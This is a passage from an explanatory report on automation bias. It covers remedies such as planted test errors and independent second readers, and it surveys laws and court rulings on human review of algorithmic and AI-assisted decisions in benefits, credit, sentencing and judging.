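**More time** would let Leila, the caseworker with six minutes per claim, read files that take 15 minutes, which training alone cannot do. The same work would then require two and a half caseworkers instead of one. But more time does not guarantee more checking. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether time pressure increases automation bias, and the countdown in their own experiment did not increase the number of harmful changes.

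Leila has to justify each rejection but not each agreement. Her office could equalize the effort by requiring a reason for each agreement too, or by letting her reject with one click. If each reason took a minute, the first change would take up more than an hour of her day and reduce the number of errors she had time to correct from four to three. One-click rejection would raise that number to seven. It is usually better to make disagreeing easier than to add work to agreeing, unless writing the reasons makes people notice errors they would have missed.

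**Test cases with known errors.** Planted errors can show whether reviewers are checking and give them a reason to check. Suppose the clerk whose system errs five times in 1,000 also receives 50 invented claims with wrong recommendations for every 1,000 real ones. If odd details appear at the same rates as before, a file with an odd detail now has about a 31% chance of containing an error, up from 4%. If missing a planted error loses the clerk as much time as missing a real one, checking these files becomes worthwhile, and the clerk catches four of the five real errors.

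The checks take about 24 hours per 1,000 real claims, and catching four real errors saves the office only eight hours, so an office that counted only its own time would reject the scheme. If each wrong decision also does a claimant harm equivalent to ten lost hours, the total saving is 48 hours and the checks are worthwhile.

**Independent second readers.** If two people each miss 40% of a system's errors, and their misses are unrelated, only 16% of the errors get past both. But if both see the same persuasive advice first, they may miss many of the same errors, and the second review would then add cost but little benefit. Software can also be the second reader. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite research on older mammogram software in which a poor system did more harm when radiologists saw its marks from the start than when they consulted it after their own reading. Seeing the marks from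 the start also made reading faster, which is one reason hospitals might prefer to show them then.

Software can reduce over-reliance by showing advice only where it is likely to help. Ana, the official who accepts the tool's answer in 80% of disagreements, got 8,200 of 10,000 cases right. If the software withheld advice whenever a file contained a letter the tool could not read, she would get 8,500 right without becoming any better at judging advice. She would lose good advice in 255 cases but avoid bad advice in many more. This remedy works only for weaknesses the designers know about.

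Software can also present evidence without recommending an answer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment with 290 participants that compared recommendations with a design that helps people test their own hypotheses. Both designs led to the same accuracy, but people who saw recommendations required less evidence before reaching a conclusion and made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible as novices. The mix matters because a benefits office, for example, could remain equally accurate while wrongly refusing more claims and wrongly paying fewer.

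### Matching remedies to causes

| Why people follow wrong advice | Remedies that address it | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention moves away from the evidence | Test cases with known errors; alerts when other models doubt the advice | Time spent on invented cases; false reassurance when models share an error |
| Checking takes effort | Explanations that make errors easy to see; quicker ways to disagree; more time | Few real decisions can be checked as easily as a maze; more staff |
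| Anchoring on the system's answer | Deciding first; withholding advice where the tool is weak | Slower decisions and some neglected good advice; uncertain protection from deciding first |
| Trust learned from a good record | Stated error rates; test cases with known errors | People may reject right advice too |
| The authority of machines | Warnings; training in how the particular tool fails | Small or inconsistent effects |
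| Blame for departing from advice | The same consequences for mistakes made with and against advice; random review of agreements | Supervisors' time; some experts may become too cautious |

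## What does the law require of the human who decides?

Few laws require an office to plant errors in its queue or make it easier to disagree with the software. Most set a condition for the human's part in the decision, such as real authority to overrule it. Leila, the caseworker with full authority and six minutes per claim, is a useful test of these conditions, because if her review satisfies a law, most rubber-stamping will too.

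### Decisions "based solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The regulation allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

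These rules do not apply if a human genuinely takes part. To rule out the token gestures that worried Wagner, European regulators state in their guidelines that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Leila has the authority, but claimants' letters are in a separate database and she has no time to read the rest of the file. On a strict reading, her office makes automated decisions. A claimant would struggle to prove this, because she signed the refusal letter and it does not show how long she spent on the decision.

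Thomas Helbing's legal commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, treats a decision as only partly automated if a person both has the power to change the machine's result and uses that power. On this view, a system that only gives a human decision-maker a probability of reoffending falls outside Article 22. Criminal courts and police come under a separate EU directive with a similar rule.

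The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) widened the rule in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, the company described its method in broad terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

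The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, SCHUFA would owe people no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the result depended on this finding of fact.

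Under the judgment, the test is how much the score determined the decision, whether or not the bank was right to follow it. The test can therefore apply to staff who rubber-stamp the score, even if no one proves a mistake. It can also apply to careful staff who follow a very accurate score, but that doesn't necessarily ban the practice, since the lender may still be able to rely on one of the exceptions.

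The judgment covers cases where one company produces the score and another uses it. If the city had built Leila's system itself, no outside company would be hiding the method, and a court might ask only whether her review was genuine. An Austrian court has now answered that question for a tool much like the Polish one.

### A ruling on Austria's job centres

Austria's employment service developed software called AMAS that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into high, medium and low groups. The low group could not get certain expensive specialised training. The country's data protection authority banned the tool from January 2021. According to a summary of the authority's case by Austria's supreme administrative court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023), only internal rules gave advisers the final decision, and those rules did not bind the service. The authority also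 thought that some decisions might rest on the software's profile of the jobseeker alone.

That court overturned an earlier judgment in the service's favour and called for a fresh review, according to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules Public Employment Service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025). In September 2025, the lower court again sided with the employment service. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* lists the safeguards that persuaded it:

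- advisers interviewed each jobseeker before assessing them, and had to depart from the score where their own judgement differed;
- the software could not overwrite an adviser's correction;
- training covered facts the software ignored, such as debts, housing and motivation;
- managers could see how often advisers changed scores, and step in if someone accepted them routinely;
- each office had an ombudsman for complaints, and a specialist who checked scores that advisers doubted.

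The data protection authority had cited experts who said that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendation without using their discretion. The court replied that there were "no indications" that advisers would do so despite clear instructions and controls.

This is a better procedure than Leila's, and the monitoring could reveal whether advisers approve scores without checking them. But the safeguards are mostly instructions and opportunities to disagree, and Polish clerks hardly ever used their right to refuse a profile. A stronger test would have taken a sample of wrong scores from the Austrian pilot and counted how many the advisers corrected. The tool will not provide that evidence now, because the service had to delete its data after the ban and the project is over despite the legal victory, according to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*.

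Article 22 works best when no human reviews the decision, even nominally. In another Austrian case, an energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application and rejected it about a minute later. The authority reconstructed the process and found that no human had taken part. In September 2025 it prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from supplying that customer's score for automated decisions without consent, as Datenschutz-Notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports. If an employee had clicked "reject" at the end of that minute, the authority could still have argued, as in SCHUFA, that the score determined the outcome.

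People who win on this point get an explanation as well as a review. Another Austrian ruling, covered in PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, requires a credit agency to describe how it actually used someone's data, in enough detail for that person to challenge the result. A jobseeker whose adviser formally decides has no such right under Article 22. *When is a decision automated?* argues that legal definitions built around automated decisions miss much of what happens in practice, where software assists officials instead of replacing them.

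### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation what qualifies.

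The new wording addresses the problem more directly than "solely" because it focuses on the quality of the review. Older guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has the same requirements as the European guidelines, and also calls for the review to cover anything the person affected has added. Leila would fail on the last point because she doesn't see the claimants' letters.

The Act also made it easier to automate decisions fully. Unless a decision involves especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin, an organisation can generally automate it, even if it is significant, provided the organisation tells people, lets them make their case and gives them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Organisations therefore have less reason to hire someone just to click "approve", because they can more easily admit that a decision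 is automated. But people then depend on the human who reviews their complaint. If that person sees the machine's answer first and has six minutes to decide, the review becomes a rubber stamp too.

### The EU law that names automation bias

The EU's AI Act is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name. Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their providers, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge of oversight must be able to:

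- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system.

Deployers, the organisations that use the system, also have duties. Article 26 requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, both start from the same suggested match, and the Act lets lawmakers waive the requirement for police and border authorities.

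The Act's high-risk list covers most of the public systems in this field. It includes tools that decide who is eligible for public benefits and tools that help police assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, such as VioGén. It also includes systems intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. Tools for routine administration, such as removing names from published rulings, are not high-risk.

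Systems that do not materially influence the decision are exempt, for instance because they only polish work a human has already finished or perform a preparatory task. A tool that corrects a judge's spelling easily qualifies. A tool that summarises the parties' arguments might count as preparatory, even though the judge may never look at anything the summary leaves out. A general chatbot is harder to classify, because the classification depends on a system's intended purpose, and judges can ask a chatbot anything.

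None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, including those in courts and benefit offices. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is 2 August 2028.

Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, they will reach further than Article 22 of the GDPR, because they cover advice as well as automated decisions. Article 86, which Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Enlightenment 4.0*, gives many people affected by these systems a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision, even when an adviser has signed it.

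It is less clear whether Leila's office would breach Article 14. The city would have to train and support her, and a regulator could argue that six minutes per case does not count as support. But the Act does not mention time per case, and it requires only that she be *able* to remain aware of automation bias. To show compliance, a provider could cite an on-screen notice and a city could cite a training course, although such measures have had small or inconsistent effects in experiments. The Act also sets no minimum share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer must catch.

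### Due process and the risk score

American courts approach the problem through due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis appealed his six-year prison sentence to the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The sentencing judge had seen his high COMPAS scores. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a secret formula and that using the score meant judging him as a member of a group.

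The court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of such scores. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report that contains a COMPAS score must also warn the judge in writing that:

- the developer keeps the weights in the formula secret;
- the score describes groups of offenders, not the individual;
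- some studies suggest that it may wrongly rate minority offenders as high-risk more often;
- nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population;
- its designers intended it for the prison service, not for sentencing.

A judge can read all five warnings and still not know whether the score in this case is wrong, because the warnings give reasons to discount every score, including the correct ones.

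A judge can nearly always find independent reasons for a sentence, so requiring them is a weaker safeguard than it looks. The judge who sentenced Loomis said later that he would have imposed the same sentence without the COMPAS score. He may have been right, or he may have been sincerely mistaken, like the pilots who "remembered" cues that had never appeared. One member of the Wisconsin Supreme Court tried to tighten the rule by writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely on" it. Outside observers can't tell which a judge did, and a judge who has already seen the score may not be able to tell either.

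In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a case about medical costs for a child with autism, in which the judge had included ChatGPT's answers to his questions in his ruling. The court found no breach of due process, because the judge had used the chatbot only after reaching and justifying his decision. It held that a machine may not replace a judge's reasoning, and that judges must be open about their use of AI and verify its output. It also ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines.

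If the judge keeps a dated draft, a court can check the order of events more easily than the judge's state of mind. But this test would miss some kinds of influence, since deciding first did little to protect the mock judges from a wrong rating. The Colombian case came before the court only because the judge disclosed what he had done.

### When an appeal court finds a bad draft

In September 2026, a Norwegian appeal court set aside an order without deciding whether AI had written any of it. Ineos, which runs a smelting plant, was suing a municipality over property tax, and the district court had refused to hear part of the case. The district court's order contained nine paragraphs of arguments Ineos had never made and left out the only one it had made. The municipality agreed that the order also misstated the municipality's arguments, but said this had not affected the result, according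 to Rett24's *Kjennelse opphevet etter KI-mistanke* (2026).

The appeal court held that the reasons were legally inadequate, whatever the cause. This rule is practical because Ineos did not have to prove what software the judge had used, and a judge could not avoid a finding of inadequacy by showing that a clerk had made the mistake.

Rett24 ran the order through a detection program, which classified the summary of the parties' arguments as entirely AI-generated and the court's own assessment as entirely human. Such programs make mistakes, so the result does not prove who wrote each part. If it is right, a judge wrote the legal analysis but failed to address the claimant's case because the summary had left it out. That would resemble an omission error, since the summary gave no sign that an argument was missing and the judge did not go back to the file.

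In the United States, a Georgia appeal court overturned a divorce decree because the trial judge's order relied on fake case law, according to ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI?* In both cases, the losing side could identify something plainly false.

### Rules for judges' own use of AI

Judges' own rules are meant to prevent such errors before a ruling is issued. They differ most on whether AI may contribute to the reasoning and whether anyone outside the judge's office can find out that it did.

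| Rules | What AI may do | Record of its use |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, guidance of October 2025 | Summaries and administration; advice against using public chatbots for legal analysis | No general duty to disclose |
| Kerala, India, policy for district courts, July 2025 | Limited support; no use for reaching findings or judgments | Courts must log each use and how a person checked it |
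| Brazil, Resolution 615 of 2025 | Help with drafting, if the judge reviews and verifies it | Automatic internal log; mention in the ruling is optional |
| Norway, draft guidance of 2026 | Draft summaries of facts, templates from earlier cases, consistency checks, proofreading | Lawyers' association wants clear traceability rules |

All of these leave the judge responsible for the ruling. Brazil's resolution also bans tools that make the user wholly dependent on the proposed result, and it bars courts from basing a decision on software that profiles people to predict reoffending. A Brazilian court therefore could not use COMPAS as Wisconsin courts do.

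If judges obeyed Kerala's ban, they could not approve an AI's judgment without deciding the case themselves, and an inspector could begin checking compliance with the log. In England and Wales, a judge who adopted a chatbot's analysis would have ignored the guidance, but the parties would normally have no way of knowing. Brazil's log helps the court's administrators more than the losing party, who may see no mention of AI in the ruling.

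Norwegian courts have had Microsoft's Copilot Chat since a project that the courts' administration, Domstoladministrasjonen, describes in *Sluttrapport* (2025). According to Gräsberg's *Norska advokatsamfundet om AI* (2026), the Norwegian lawyers' association responded to the administration's draft guidance in October 2026 by warning of automation bias. It argued that a well-written and apparently balanced AI draft can "set the premises for the further analysis" even if the judge only wanted a tool.

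The association wants no AI in weighing evidence, applying the law or justifying the ruling. It would accept help with language, structure or proofreading once the judge has finished the legal work. This resembles the AI Act's exemption for polishing completed human work, and the Ineos order may explain why the association does not want to rely on the exemption for preparatory tasks. Judges would, however, lose AI summaries in long cases, where summaries save the most time and where a judge working alone may also overlook an argument. A court could keep the summaries and require each party to confirm the account of its own arguments before the judge decides.

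Elsewhere, judges are still waiting for rules. Karpmyr (2026) reports in *Rektorn* that the acting head of Sweden's judicial training academy described frustration among judges, some of whom want clearer guidelines. The acting head also thought that the courts should not be the first to adopt AI. American federal judges told the Northwestern researchers that AI adoption was outpacing training, according to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026).

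### Can a litigant sue a judge who let AI decide?

In August 2026, a federal court in Nevada dismissed a claim that a family-court judge, Mari Parlade, had relied "wholly" on AI. T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer representing himself, brought the claim after Parlade rejected five of his motions because they lacked a required heading. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Phillips said the heading was there, but not in capital letters. He took this as proof that software had read the motions and that the judge had never looked at them.

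American judges have absolute immunity from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even malicious ones. Phillips argued that a ruling made without human thought is not a judicial act. The court disagreed, writing that issuing a ruling "is clearly a normal judicial function", and found nothing to suggest that the judge had acted clearly outside her jurisdiction (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made*).

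The ruling does not establish that Parlade used AI, since the court never had to decide that, and Berman notes that no fact in the decision supports the allegation. A human clerk can also be strict about capital letters. The ruling does not permit judges to delegate their decisions either. It applies the ordinary rule that a party who thinks a judge decided badly should appeal. In an earlier order in the case, *Order to Show Cause* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada counted at least ten federal suits by Phillips over his treatment in the state courts, none of them successful. A better-documented claim might have received a fuller discussion, but immunity would probably have defeated it too.

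Under this approach, whether an act is judicial depends on the kind of act and where it took place, not on how much thought the judge gave it. The test would not exclude a decision even if the judge admitted to rubber-stamping it.

### Do oversight duties legitimise bad tools?

Ben Green, who ran the experiment on risk scores with Chen, thinks that laws of this kind can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask, because they cannot reliably tell good advice from bad. He also argued that the promise of a human check still makes it acceptable for governments to adopt tools that would otherwise look too flawed to use. When something goes wrong, the official takes the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

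Clyde (2021) also argues, in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, that an office with enough staff to review every decision thoroughly enough to justify it as their own would not need the software. That is true of Leila's office, but offices can also review only some decisions, as the German lenders do with cases their software marks as uncertain.

Green's first objection is too strong if it means that people never catch errors. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County noticed many wrong scores, but errors planted in GPT-4o's output misled even trained physicians. Since oversight sometimes fails, a law that simply assumes it works is hard to defend. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to show that the tool is suitable and produce evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public would then have a chance to reject the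 proposal before anyone used the tool.

Defenders of a human decision-maker reply that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. A named official can hear the claimant, must give reasons and can lose their job for carelessness. A party can appeal against a judge's ruling because the judge owed that party an answer, and Ineos won for this reason. Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, told the ABA Journal that lawyers' mistakes with AI lead to sanctions, but "When judges do it, it becomes the law." On this view, an identifiable person must answer for the ruling, whether or not they are good at spotting a machine's mistakes.

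The reply is convincing about reasons and appeals, but less so about responsibility. Phillips could not have recovered damages from Parlade even if his story was true, and punishing Leila would not give her successor more than six minutes. A right of appeal also does not depend on a human having made the first decision. Article 22 lets people contest decisions that nobody reviewed, and a tribunal can overturn an automated refusal as readily as one signed by a person. An appeal does need a reviewer who looks at the case afresh and a statement of reasons detailed enough to challenge.

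Lawmakers could keep the named official and also adopt Green's burden of proof. The AI Act does part of this. Before using most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, a public body must assess the effects on people's rights and describe how humans will oversee the system, but it does not have to test whether those humans catch the system's mistakes.
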